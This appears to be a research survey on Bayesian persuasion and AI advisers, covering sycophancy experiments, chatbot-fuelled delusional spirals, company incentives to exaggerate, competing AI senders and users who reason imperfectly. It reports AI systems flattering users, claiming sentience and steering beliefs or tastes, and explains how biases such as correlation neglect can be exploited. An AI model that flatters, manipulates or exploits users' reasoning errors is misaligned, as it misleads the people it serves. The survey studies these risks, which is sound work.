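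A sender with a preferred conclusion can also restrict itself to true facts. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender that has many accurate anecdotes, can pass on only one, and wants the receiver's action to be somewhat higher or lower than she would choose. Without commitment, the sender tends to pick an extreme anecdote. A Bayesian receiver who knows the sender's bias corrects for it, so the sender cannot shift her belief on average. Her belief is still less precise, because extreme anecdotes can be a poor guide to the typical case. She may learn more from a like-minded friend with one anecdote than from a biased expert with thousands. If the sender can commit, it generally reports the most representative anecdote.

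A sycophantic bot's bias is in one way harder to correct for than the expert's, which always has the same direction. The direction of the bot's bias depends on what the user has just said, so she has to keep track of how she phrased each question.

### Whether people discount agreement

Experiments suggest that people discount agreement in some settings but not in others. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a user who tells a chatbot her current hypothesis. The chatbot generates examples that fit the hypothesis, and she mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users state hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, their average belief does not change. The examples then appear as often as users expect, so Bayes plausibility holds. But each user who repeatedly sees examples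 that fit one hypothesis becomes more certain of it.

In an experiment testing this, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many other rules fit, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated how likely it was to be right and saw a new sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
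|---|---|---|
| At random among even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot in the confirming group was sycophantic but truthful, because its prompt required every sequence to obey the real rule. The unmodified chatbot, which had no instruction to agree, produced nearly the same results. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting groups was too small to rule out chance, but the difference in confidence was much clearer. More people dropped out of the random group.

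Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, find a more reassuring result. In their experiment, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or give away. They first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but it still brought participants with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the AI would push them apart.

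Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which the AI adds a slant of size β, in the direction of the user's leaning, to what it has found out. A rational user subtracts the slant she expects and gives the rest of the message a weight w. The gap between two users with opposite leanings then changes by

w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Suppose the users start 2 units apart and w is 0.5. If they expect the slant, the gap shrinks by 1, however large the slant is. If the slant is 0.5 more than they expect, the gap shrinks by only 0.5, and if it is more than 1 above what they expect, the gap widens. As in the 1/99 calculation, the result depends on whether the user's model of the AI is right.

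The evidence fits this model fairly well. When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted the AI to be even more sycophantic, the narrowing almost disappeared, but participants' views still did not move apart compared with those of participants who had no AI. Views converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, who might have a better idea of how much it flatters.

The two experiments also differ in the information the AI provided. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants received facts and counterarguments along with the slant, and they became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. In the number game, the confirming chatbot's examples gave participants no reason to question their hypothesis.

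In the most serious cases, chatbots appear to do more than select true facts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users whose chatbot conversations had harmed them psychologically. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages, although the project's Stanford page puts the figure at more than 70 percent. The chatbots also misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21 percent of their messages, so they were closer to Chandra and colleagues' fabricating bot than to their truthful one. Because the study selected users who had suffered harm, its figures cannot be used to estimate how often sycophancy leads to delusion.

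The bot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no beliefs that build up over a conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking to model how user and chatbot reinforce each other's false statements. In the model, this influence accumulates and decays over time, so an earlier false statement can still affect a later reply.

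### Why a company might choose a sycophantic policy

Researchers usually trace sycophancy to training, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that it can also arise when nobody rewards agreement. In the paper's model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, but the AI may be less reliable on the user's topic. The company wants the user to think the AI is as reliable on that topic as advertised. It commits to a rule for turning the AI's estimates into answers, and the user knows the rule.

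More reliable sources give bolder answers, meaning answers further from what the user already believed. Suppose an AI as good as advertised would move 80 percent of the way from the user's prior estimate to what its evidence indicates, while the actual AI has weaker evidence and should move only 50 percent of the way. Its honest answers would stay suspiciously close to her prior estimate. If she never checks answers, the company does best by making the AI exaggerate, with each answer 26 percent further from her prior estimate than the AI's own estimate is.

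Checking an answer reveals the truth, and the less reliable AI's answers tend to be further from the truth. If the user checks every answer, the best amount of exaggeration in this example falls to 9 percent. Cheng and Reshidi prove that checking all answers at the same rate never reduces this amount to zero.

The result changes if she checks surprising answers more often than answers she expected, because the company then has a reason to move answers toward what she already believes. If the rate of checking rises steeply enough with surprise, every optimal policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. This happens even though the company has no preferred conclusion about the topic and only wants its AI to look reliable.

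The amount of sycophancy depends on the topic. It disappears on topics where the AI is almost as reliable as advertised, and on topics where it has almost no useful evidence. Between these extremes, a user who accepts welcome answers and checks only surprising ones gives the company a reason to have the AI agree with her. If she checks both equally often, the company no longer has that reason, but the answers will be bolder than the evidence warrants.

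## Several AI systems with different aims advising one user

A shopper who doubts her assistant can ask a second AI, but whether this helps depends on the second AI's aim. Suppose it is a budgeting app whose payoff is 1 if she skips the plan and 0 if she buys it, and both AIs have full data on whether the plan suits her. On its own, the budgeting app would tell her nothing, because she skips the plan by default. When both advise her, she learns for certain whether the plan suits her.

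In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) model several senders who commit to signaling schemes at the same time and a receiver who sees all the messages. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. A set of posteriors can therefore be an equilibrium only if no sender would gain by splitting one of them further, which means that every sender's value function must equal its concave envelope at every posterior in the set. With two or more senders, any Bayes-plausible set that meets this condition is an equilibrium, because all the senders can use the same scheme and none gains by adding to it.

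The shopping assistant's value function touches its envelope at beliefs of 0 and of 0.5 or higher, while the budgeting app's touches its envelope at beliefs below 0.5 and at 1. Only the beliefs 0 and 1 are in both sets, so the user always learns whether the plan suits her, and she is right every time instead of 70 percent of the time. Gentzkow and Kamenica's version adds a defense attorney to the example of the prosecutor and the judge.

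If the second AI is another shopping assistant that also wants her to buy, the 3/7 scheme remains an equilibrium, because neither assistant gains by revealing more when her posteriors are 0 and 0.5. She is still right only 70 percent of the time. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, since neither assistant can undo what the other reveals, but both would earn less from it. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this kind of prediction unappealing and suggest looking at the least informative equilibria.

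Even opponents may both want to hide something. In another version of the trial, the attorneys disagree about the verdict, but neither wants a terrorist organization to learn how the CIA got the defendant's confession. At one intermediate level of concern for secrecy, they can leave the judge with a posterior of 0.25 or 0.75, so she is right only 75 percent of the time. If they could collude, they would reveal nothing. Similarly, two AI companies might compete over which plan a user buys while both preferring that she not learn what they do with her data.

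Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competition tends to increase what the receiver learns, but they also show that it can hurt her. In one example, two identical senders benefit only if she learns an important fact and stays unsure about a trivial one. A single sender would reveal only the important fact. But if both senders reveal the trivial fact, neither can undo that alone or gain by adding the important one, so she can be left without the fact that matters.

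The general result also depends on each sender being able to choose any signal, including one correlated with the others' signals. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) drops this assumption and finds that the effect of competition is ambiguous. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also identifies settings in which more senders leave the receiver worse off.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

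In equilibrium, each AI company uses its best scheme given what the others do. A single sender can find its best scheme by solving a linear program. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that with just two senders who draw their messages independently, finding one sender's best scheme given the other's is NP-hard, even to a very close approximation. Each of the rival's messages leaves the user with a different belief, so the second sender in effect has to write one scheme for many users with different priors.

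Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. This holds even with two senders, two states and four actions, if the senders have many messages and the user is sometimes indifferent between actions when she knows the state.

If the user always has a single best action, full revelation is an equilibrium that is easy to find, even when no single AI can name that action. Suppose three assistants advise on nine products, arranged in a three-by-three grid, and each can send only three different messages. The first gives the row of the best product, the second gives the column, and the third gives the remainder when the sum of the row and column numbers is divided by three. Any two of these messages identify the product, so no assistant can hide it from the user by changing its own scheme.

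Hossain and colleagues generated 1,250 random games with two or four senders, trained neural networks to approximate the senders' payoffs, and searched for local equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its signaling scheme. These equilibria typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full revelation would. AI companies that adjust their models in small steps could likewise end up withholding information from users without agreeing to do so.

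### When the user's aims are a mix of the AIs' aims

Collina and colleagues avoid having to compute equilibria by proving a result that holds in all of them. Their main condition, called approximate market alignment, concerns the AIs as a group. There must be non-negative weights w, adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every action and every state,

|Σ wᵢ × (payoff of AI i) + c − (user's payoff)| ≤ ε

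The error ε is zero if some weighted combination of the AIs' payoffs equals the user's payoff up to a constant. No single AI's payoff has to be close to hers, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

Their example of a doctor advised by medical models shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three drugs, A, B and C, each made by a different company with its own model. Exactly one drug works for the patient, and all three are equally likely to be the right one. The doctor gets 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each model gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its company's drug, so it prefers that drug even when another would work. If model A were the only adviser, it would do best to recommend drug A every time, and the doctor would be right a third of the time.

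With all three models, she prescribes exactly one drug, so exactly one model gets the bonus. The average of their payoffs is 2/3 plus the doctor's payoff, which satisfies the condition with equal weights and no error. She then always prescribes the right drug in every equilibrium:

1. Any one model could switch to telling the doctor which drug works. She would then always prescribe it, whatever the other two models told her.
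2. After switching, that model would get 1 for the right prescription, plus the bonus of 2 in the third of cases where its own drug is the right one. This makes 5/3 on average.
3. In equilibrium, no model can gain by switching. Each must therefore already be getting at least 5/3, and the three together at least 5.
4. The three models' total payoff is always 2 for the bonus plus 3 times the probability that the doctor is right. It can reach 5 only if that probability is 1.

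The general proof uses a weighted sum instead of a plain total. This sum approximates the user's payoff to within ε, both in equilibrium and after the switch, so she may lose up to 2ε. The argument requires every AI to have access to the truth about every option, including its competitors' products. This is plausible in medicine, since Gentzkow and Kamenica note that pharmaceutical companies occasionally advertise clinical trials showing a rival drug's side effects.

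Different aims among the AIs do not guarantee that the user benefits if each AI ignores the others. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a judge's payoff is exactly the sum of a prosecutor's and a defense attorney's, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Each attorney uses the scheme that would be best for him if he were the only sender. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge convicts by default, and the defense attorney passes off half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, the same as with no advice, whereas knowing the truth would give her 2. In the drug example, the doctor benefits because each company responds to what its rivals' models would tell the doctor.

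### Three kinds of user

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of their result, which differ in how the user deals with the AIs.

| What the user does | What else has to hold | What she gets in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all the AIs and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned AI could teach her exactly which action is best | At most 2ε less than with a perfectly aligned AI |
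| Talks to all the AIs, honestly reports her estimates, and usually picks the best action | Her information and the AIs' are substitutes | At most 2ε less than with everyone's information, minus further error terms |
| Compares all the AIs and then uses only the best one | Nothing | At most 2ε less than with a perfectly aligned AI |

The first version applies to the doctor above. It requires a user who knows the conversation rules of several AIs and can work out the best way to question them.

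In the second version, the user follows a simple routine. She tells each AI in every round how good she currently thinks each action is, and at the end she chooses at random, with better actions more likely. Her information and the AIs' are substitutes if learning one makes the other less useful, as when both have noisy readings of the same thing. The result is less practical than it sounds because, with two actions and a 1 percent chance of failure, the proof needs about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to bring its bound on her estimation error down to 0.1. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

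The third version may be the most relevant to how organizations buy AI. If the model that won a hospital's contract left the hospital more than 2ε worse off than a perfectly aligned model would, any rival could win the contract by offering what the aligned model would. Since no rival gains by doing so in equilibrium, the same weighted sum implies that the hospital's shortfall is at most 2ε.

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) also studies a receiver who deals with only one of several senders, and finds that two senders are enough for full information. According to Collina and colleagues, that result relies on senders being unsure of each other's aims and on each having some chance of being perfectly aligned with the receiver, neither of which their own condition requires.

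### Where the condition fails

Adding more assistants doesn't help if they all want the user to buy the plan. Any weighted average of their payoffs rewards a purchase equally whether or not the plan suits her, while her own payoff from buying is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average must therefore differ from her payoff by at least 0.5 in one of these cases, so the guarantee is at most 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is no use to her. The same problem arises if all the assistants gain when she keeps chatting, because every average of their payoffs favors more chatting even when she would be better off stopping.

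The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The shopping assistant and the budgeting app also fail it, with an error of 0.5, because neither cares whether the plan suits her. She still learns the truth, because their interests are exactly opposed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that opposed senders can be forced into full revelation even when their messages are independent. Collina and colleagues point out that this result requires the user to have a different best action in every state. This requirement holds for one plan that either suits her or doesn't, but not for a decision with more states than actions.

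The result in the drug example also depends on which companies have models and who sponsors them. If company C had no model, the error would rise to 0.5 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. If company A sponsored all three models, each would get the bonus for drug A. In one equilibrium, all three would then stay silent, and the doctor would prescribe drug A and be right a third of the time. A user who counts brands may therefore greatly overestimate how many different interests her advisers represent.

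Collusion does little harm when the condition holds exactly. The three medical models' total payoff is highest when the doctor is always right, so any deal that misled her would leave less to share among them. This depends on the weights being equal. If matching her payoff required giving one model twice the weight of the others, companies that could pay each other would maximize the unweighted total, which would no longer match her interests. Collusion is more dangerous when the AIs share an aim that the user doesn't, as with the attorneys who both wanted secrecy.

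Shared training raises a similar problem. Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also hold because developers try to align their models with users and miss in different directions. If each model's errors are independent and average to zero, a plain average of enough models comes close to the user's payoff. Their formula for how many are enough is

k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln(failure probability)] / (2ε²)

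For three drugs, three states, an error of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, this gives 295 models. That is far more than the number of leading developers, and real models' errors are unlikely to be independent, since developers use similar data and methods. If raters at every company reward agreement, all the models will lean toward sycophancy, and averaging them won't remove it.

The AIs may also have different data. Collina and colleagues assume that all the AIs observe the same things, so any one of them could reveal everything. If model A had data only on drug A, it could not reveal to the doctor whether B or C works, and the first step of the proof would fail. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies senders who each privately observe a different part of the state. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), Au and Kawai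 consider senders who each disclose information about the quality of their own proposal. Each sender reveals more as the number of competitors grows, but discloses everything only in the limit of infinitely many competitors.

Finally, many people use whichever assistant came with their phone. The third theorem protects a user who consults a single AI, but only if she has compared it with the others and would switch to a better one. Without that threat, she faces a single sender, the case Yachbes and Tardos analyze, and may gain nothing from its advice. Comparing AIs properly is also hard, because she has to judge how good her decisions would be with each of them over many cases. She could prefer an assistant because it is pleasant to use, even if another gives better advice.

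### Testing the condition on data

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AIs can match a person better than any single AI. For the ETHICS dataset, they prompted GPT-4.1 mini to act as an everyday person with common sense and score 1,000 moral scenarios from 0 to 100. These scores stood in for the user's payoffs. Another model rephrased the prompt in 100 ways to produce 100 slightly different AIs. For MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the target was the average human rating of each film, and the AIs again came from 100 variations of one prompt.

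OpinionQA contains answers to Pew Research opinion surveys from human respondents and nine language models. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 respondents from each survey panel and tried to reproduce each person's answers from the models' answers.

| Dataset | Stand-in for the user | AIs | Error of the best weighted combination, compared with the best single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | GPT-4.1 mini with the original prompt | 100 rephrased prompts | 52% lower |
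| MovieLens | Average human rating of each film | 100 rephrased prompts | 75% lower |
| OpinionQA | Individual survey respondents | 9 language models | Consistently lower |

They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest, so the improvement is not just overfitting. The best combination gave weight to only about 18 of the 100 AIs for ETHICS and about 26 for MovieLens. A simple average did poorly, and for MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI. The results were similar when the AIs started from six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

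These tests support the idea that a combination of varied models can match a target that no single model matches, but they do not fully test the condition in the theorems. They report mean squared error, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error over all actions and states. A 52 percent fall in squared error is also a fall of only about 30 percent in the typical error. The ETHICS target came from the same model as the AIs, which makes it easier to match than a real person. Most importantly, the tests measure how models rate films and answer surveys, while the theorems concern what AI companies want users to do. A model could share a user's taste in films and still steer her toward its owner's streaming service.

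### Simulated competition

Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one AI. They used two invented sets of payoffs and one built from MovieLens, with five or six AIs in each. Every AI starts with the scheme it would use as the only sender, and the user picks the AI whose scheme is best for her. The others then take turns offering a new scheme whenever they can find one that is better for both themselves and the user.

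In the drug example, the process could start with each model always recommending its own drug. If the doctor picks model A, she is right a third of the time. Model B then offers to recommend drug A when it works and drug B otherwise. The doctor would be right two thirds of the time, and model B's payoff would rise from 1/3 to 2. Model C now has to beat two thirds. If schemes can't randomize, it can only do that by always telling the truth, which raises its own payoff from 2/3 to 5/3. No model can then make the doctor a better offer, so the process ends.

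In the simulations, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum, even in the worst equilibrium, and was usually above it. Adding a second AI usually raised the payoff significantly, so a small market may already provide much of the benefit. The simulated AIs could find improvements because they had only a few states and actions to consider. Hossain and colleagues' hardness results suggest that real companies could not count on doing the same. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that models without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents retain more between sessions.

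### Many users with different aims

An AI company serves many people, and a mix of AIs that suits one user may not suit another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends Collina and colleagues' model to many users with different payoffs. Companies that offer personalized models can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, for example by using memory of earlier conversations. If a version of the weighted-combination condition holds across users and companies, every user does as well in every equilibrium as she would with a fully aligned model.

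Personalization can hurt a user who has only one shopping assistant, because it lets the assistant give less reliable advice to people who are easily persuaded. When companies compete, one that knows what a user wants can also use that knowledge to offer her something better than its rivals do. Personal data therefore helps her only if other companies have it too and she is willing to switch. If only one assistant remembers years of her conversations, it could use what it knows as if it had no competitors.

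## Users who reason imperfectly and preferences that change

The guarantee that advice never leaves a user worse off on average assumes that her prior is right, that she applies Bayes' rule without error and that her preferences stay fixed. An AI that knows how one of these assumptions fails can design its scheme to exploit the failure. Some users are then worse off with an assistant than without one, although a few kinds of mistake protect users from this.

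### Disagreement about the odds

Suppose the plan still suits 30 percent of users, but the shopper believes it suits 40 percent. Without advice she still skips it. She buys a plan with a badge if she thinks at least half of such plans suit her. By her figures, the assistant can badge up to two thirds (0.4/0.6) of unsuitable plans. An assistant that has the right figure can therefore sell to 76.7 percent of users like her (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3). These users choose correctly only 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if they ignored the assistant.

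These users know the scheme and update correctly, so the loss comes entirely from their mistaken prior. They have no way of noticing it in advance, because by their own figures they expect to be right 60 percent of the time, the same as if they skipped every plan. A user who errs in the other direction, and believes that the plan suits only 20 percent, gets a badge that appears on a quarter of unsuitable plans, and she is right 82.5 percent of the time.

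Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, show that the envelope method carries over to such disagreements. With two states, the user's odds after any message are

AI's odds × (user's prior odds / AI's prior odds)

The correction factor is the same for every message and every scheme. Each AI posterior therefore corresponds to exactly one user posterior, so the AI can draw its value function over its own beliefs and take the concave envelope as before. Disagreement changes how often the AI expects each message to occur, but it doesn't enlarge the set of belief distributions that the AI can produce.

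With three or more states, different priors are enough to make persuasion profitable in cases where a shared prior would rule it out. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat's probabilities are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. She already considers him too optimistic, and she expects that revealing everything would lower his effort on average. Her best experiment reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it isn't, in which case his expectation rises to 1.83. If it is, his expectation falls to 1.5. She therefore expects an average effort of 1.8, while he expects the average to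 stay at 1.7.

Alonso and Câmara find that the sender gains from persuasion for almost every pair of sender and receiver priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals his expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action.

### Reacting too little or too much

A user may also have the right prior and misjudge the evidence. Let p be the probability that Bayes' rule gives after a message, and suppose that the shopper's actual belief is

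0.3 + k × (p − 0.3)

with a cutoff at 0 and 1. A Bayesian has k = 1. A user with k = 0.5 moves only half as far as she should, and one with k = 1.5 moves one and a half times as far. She buys when her belief reaches one half, so the assistant has to bring the true probability up to 0.3 + 0.2/k. That is 0.7 for the first user and 0.43 for the second.

| How far the user moves, compared with Bayes' rule | Badge on unsuitable plans | Users who buy | Users who are right |
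|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as far | No badge can persuade her | 0% | 70% |
| Half as far | 18% | 42.9% | 87.1% |
| Exactly as far | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| One and a half times as far | 56% | 69.2% | 60.8% |

The user who over-reacts does worse than she would with no advice at all, even though she knows how often unsuitable plans carry the badge. The user who under-reacts gains for the same reason as the shopper who commits to a high threshold, but she needs no willpower. If she under-reacts too much, though, even proof that the plan suits her won't persuade her to buy.

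Both effects arise because the assistant adapts to its users. Under-reaction helps a user only when the assistant has to adjust its badge to compensate. If the assistant kept the 90/20 badge for all users, the user with k = 0.5 would hold a belief of 0.48 after seeing a badge. She would skip every plan and be right 70 percent of the time, while a Bayesian would be right 83 percent of the time.

De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, work out when the envelope method still works despite such errors. The user's belief must be a fixed distortion of the correct posterior, regardless of which scheme produced the message. The AI then replaces its value function with the payoff it gets when the user acts on the distorted belief, and takes the envelope of that. Many rules from psychology and economics meet this condition, including the one above and the case of different priors.

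De Clippel and Zhang also show that a biased user can do better than a rational one. In the earlier example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the user wants to buy only above 0.7, but the assistant recommends everything above 0.4. By their formula, a user who moves only four sevenths of the way from her prior to the correct posterior makes the assistant recommend exactly the products above 0.7. A bias in the product's favor has the opposite effect. Their 2022 published version covers in more detail when persuasion harms the receiver.

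A common rule in this literature, by the economist David Grether, puts exponents on the two parts of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio of the message)^β × (prior odds)^α

Here the likelihood ratio is the message's probability if the plan suits the user, divided by its probability if it doesn't. With α below 1 she neglects base rates, and with β above 1 she reads too much into each message. The assistant can put the badge on a share (3/7)^(α/β) of unsuitable plans. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, that share is 65 percent, so 75.8 percent of users buy and only 54.2 percent of all users make the right choice. The share depends only on α/β, so it is the same for a user with an α of 1 and a β of 2.

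Timing also matters when users don't update as Bayesians. A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in stages, but the user who moves half as far still gives the plan a probability of 0.15 after the assistant has shown that it doesn't suit her. If she treats 0.15 as her new prior, the assistant can run a second round of badges and sell to about 3 percent of these users. Azrieli and Das, in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that in many standard settings a sender gains from informing such a receiver in steps. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also studies a sender that can reveal information gradually, and describes this option as particularly important when the receiver is not Bayesian.

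### Why reasons can sell better than recommendations

In the basic model, an assistant that writes three paragraphs can do no better than one that answers "buy" or "skip". De Clippel and Zhang find that this result holds for fewer kinds of distortion than the envelope does. It holds when the distortion maps straight lines between beliefs onto straight lines, as the half-as-far rule does, but fails for Grether's rule when β differs from 1 and there are at least three states.

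For example, suppose a plan is equally likely to save the user money, save her time or be useless. She buys only if she thinks it has at most a 20 percent chance of being useless, and her β is 2. An assistant limited to the word "buy" can say it for every useful plan and 71 percent of useless ones, so it sells 90 percent of the time. An assistant that gives reasons can sell more often by saying "this saves money" for plans that save money, "this saves time" for plans that save time, and one or the other at random for useless plans.

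After "this saves money", the correct probability that the plan is useless is one third, the same as before the conversation. But the user squares the likelihoods of 1 and 1/2 to get 1 and 1/4, so she puts the probability at 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent, and buys every time. The assistant has told her nothing about whether the plan is useful, and a Bayesian would never have bought it after these messages.

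Repetition can work similarly. A user with correlation neglect treats several pieces of evidence as independent when they come from the same source. If the assistant states the badge's content in three different ways, she counts it three times, which amounts to a β of 3. The assistant can then sell to 83 percent of users, of whom only 47 percent are right to buy. This error doesn't fit de Clippel and Zhang's condition, because her belief depends on how the assistant divides up its message as well as on what the message shows. They cite work by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin in which a sender facing such a receiver can come close to getting its favorite outcome every time. Correlation neglect may be the most relevant of these errors for chat assistants, which can rephrase a point any number of times.

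### Small mistakes and learning from experience

Not every mistake is systematic. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, consider a user who may take any action within γ of her best payoff. They assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that each action is the only best one in some state. The sender's best payoff then changes by at most

γ / (smallest prior probability of any state × smallest cost of a wrong action in a known state)

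In the running example, a tolerance of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.02 / (0.3 × 1), or about 7 percentage points of sales. The true effect is smaller, because the shopper certainly buys when her belief is above 0.51 and may buy when it is at least 0.49. The assistant can therefore sell to between 58.8 and 61.2 percent of users, depending on what the shopper chooses between those two thresholds.

The proof makes a scheme more robust by replacing the AI's recommendation, in a small share of cases, with the action that is best for the user, which gives her a definite reason to comply. This fails if she is indifferent in the state where the AI, as sender, needs her cooperation. In Chen and Lin's example, the sender's payoff falls from 0.5 to zero.

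A user who learns by trial is a different matter. Chen and Lin describe a sender that wants the receiver to guess wrong about a state that is equally likely to be good or bad. If she knew the scheme, the sender could do no better than silence, and she would be right half the time. Suppose instead that she goes by her record with each message and guesses whichever state has been more common behind it. The sender can use two labels, red and blue:

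1. It labels cases blue until a good one comes up, and labels that one red.
2. It goes back to blue until a bad one comes up, and labels that one red.
3. It repeats this forever, so the cases behind the red label alternate between good and bad.

When her record with red shows equal numbers of good and bad cases, she guesses at random. When it shows one more good case than bad, she guesses "good", and the next case is bad. She is wrong three quarters of the time on red and half the time on blue. The two labels are equally common, so she is right only 37.5 percent of the time.

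The shopping assistant can't gain from this trick. Suppose the shopper eventually learns whether each plan would have suited her, and buys a plan only while at least half of those she has seen with the same label were suitable. However the assistant labels the plans, she can buy barely more than two for every suitable one, so the limit is again about 60 percent of plans.

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) gives general conditions under which a learner is safe from exploitation. A no-regret learner does at least as well in the long run as she would have with any fixed response to each message, but a sender that changes its scheme over time can still exploit some learners of this kind. A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard, under which she also could not have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as skipping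 every time she bought. If she has no private information, a sender can get at most the committed payoff from her, plus an amount that vanishes with time.

In Lin and Chen's model, the sender makes no commitment, but it can get close to the payoff it would earn with commitment by using the same scheme throughout with any no-regret learner. This supports treating a deployed model with fixed weights as a committed sender, even if its users never see a description of its scheme.

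### What is known about how people update

These errors can help or hurt a real shopper, depending on which way she errs. De Clippel and Zhang cite experiments in which people depart systematically from Bayes' rule, and evidence that judges neglect base rates. These findings concern statistical reasoning in general, and a person who knows that somebody is trying to sell her something may reason differently.

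In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a persuasion game with real stakes. They use the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913, and treat the prosecution as the sender and the court as the receiver. They fitted Grether's two exponents to the verdicts for 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases, then asked language models to decide the same cases. Stronger models that received the fitted equation matched the real verdicts more often than models told to play a persona, by roughly 4.7 to 9.1 percent.

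This suggests that a simple equation captures something about how these courts decided, but it doesn't establish that they over-reacted or under-reacted to the prosecution. A verdict is a yes-or-no choice, and in the badge calculation above, only the ratio of the two exponents affected such a choice. A court that demanded more certainty before convicting would also look much like one that gave too little weight to the evidence. In addition, the prosecutors were not following a known signaling scheme.

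Most of the study concerns language models in the role of the court. Even when told to follow Bayes' rule, they convicted more often if the evidence most favorable to the prosecution came first. Cheng and colleagues also trained small models as prosecutors. Models trained against courts with a mixture of reasoning errors shifted beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian courts, including when the court was GPT-5-mini. A company could therefore exploit its users' biases without knowing what they are, by training a model on simulated users who share them.

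### Learning a taste and acquiring one

All of these users have fixed preferences, and only their beliefs go wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow also take preferences as given. But people who use an AI every day for years may come to want different things.

Suppose a music app plays jazz to a listener who has never tried it, and a month later she plays jazz every evening. Her behavior is consistent with two explanations. She may have learned that she enjoys jazz, in which case whether she enjoys it was the state, the tracks were messages, and her payoff from hearing music she enjoys never changed. Or the month of listening may have changed her payoffs, so that a track now gives her pleasure it would not have given her before.

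Some preference changes are hard to interpret as learning about fixed tastes. For example, an app might lead a man with no interest in betting through free games and small stakes until he bets every day. We could model this as learning by adding a state, "would enjoy betting after three months of practice", that he discovers to be true. But then nobody's tastes could ever change, and any successful conditioning would count as information.

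The other reading, that the AI changed the user's preferences, is hard to apply to some cases. A woman who studied law to please her parents might try carpentry at a chatbot's suggestion and never go back. Her stated preference has reversed, but she may plausibly say that she never wanted to be a lawyer and has only now realized it. A rule against AI systems changing what people want might have kept her in law.

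Some engineers have set out to build systems that shift users' tastes. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) proposes a recommender that leads a user step by step toward an item the platform has chosen. In the paper's example, the user has watched only *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the target is the romance *The Notebook*. The system first recommends *The Abyss*, *The Terminator*, *Avatar* and *Titanic*, so that no single step is far from what the user already likes. It also estimates how open each user is to influence and takes bigger steps with those who are more open.

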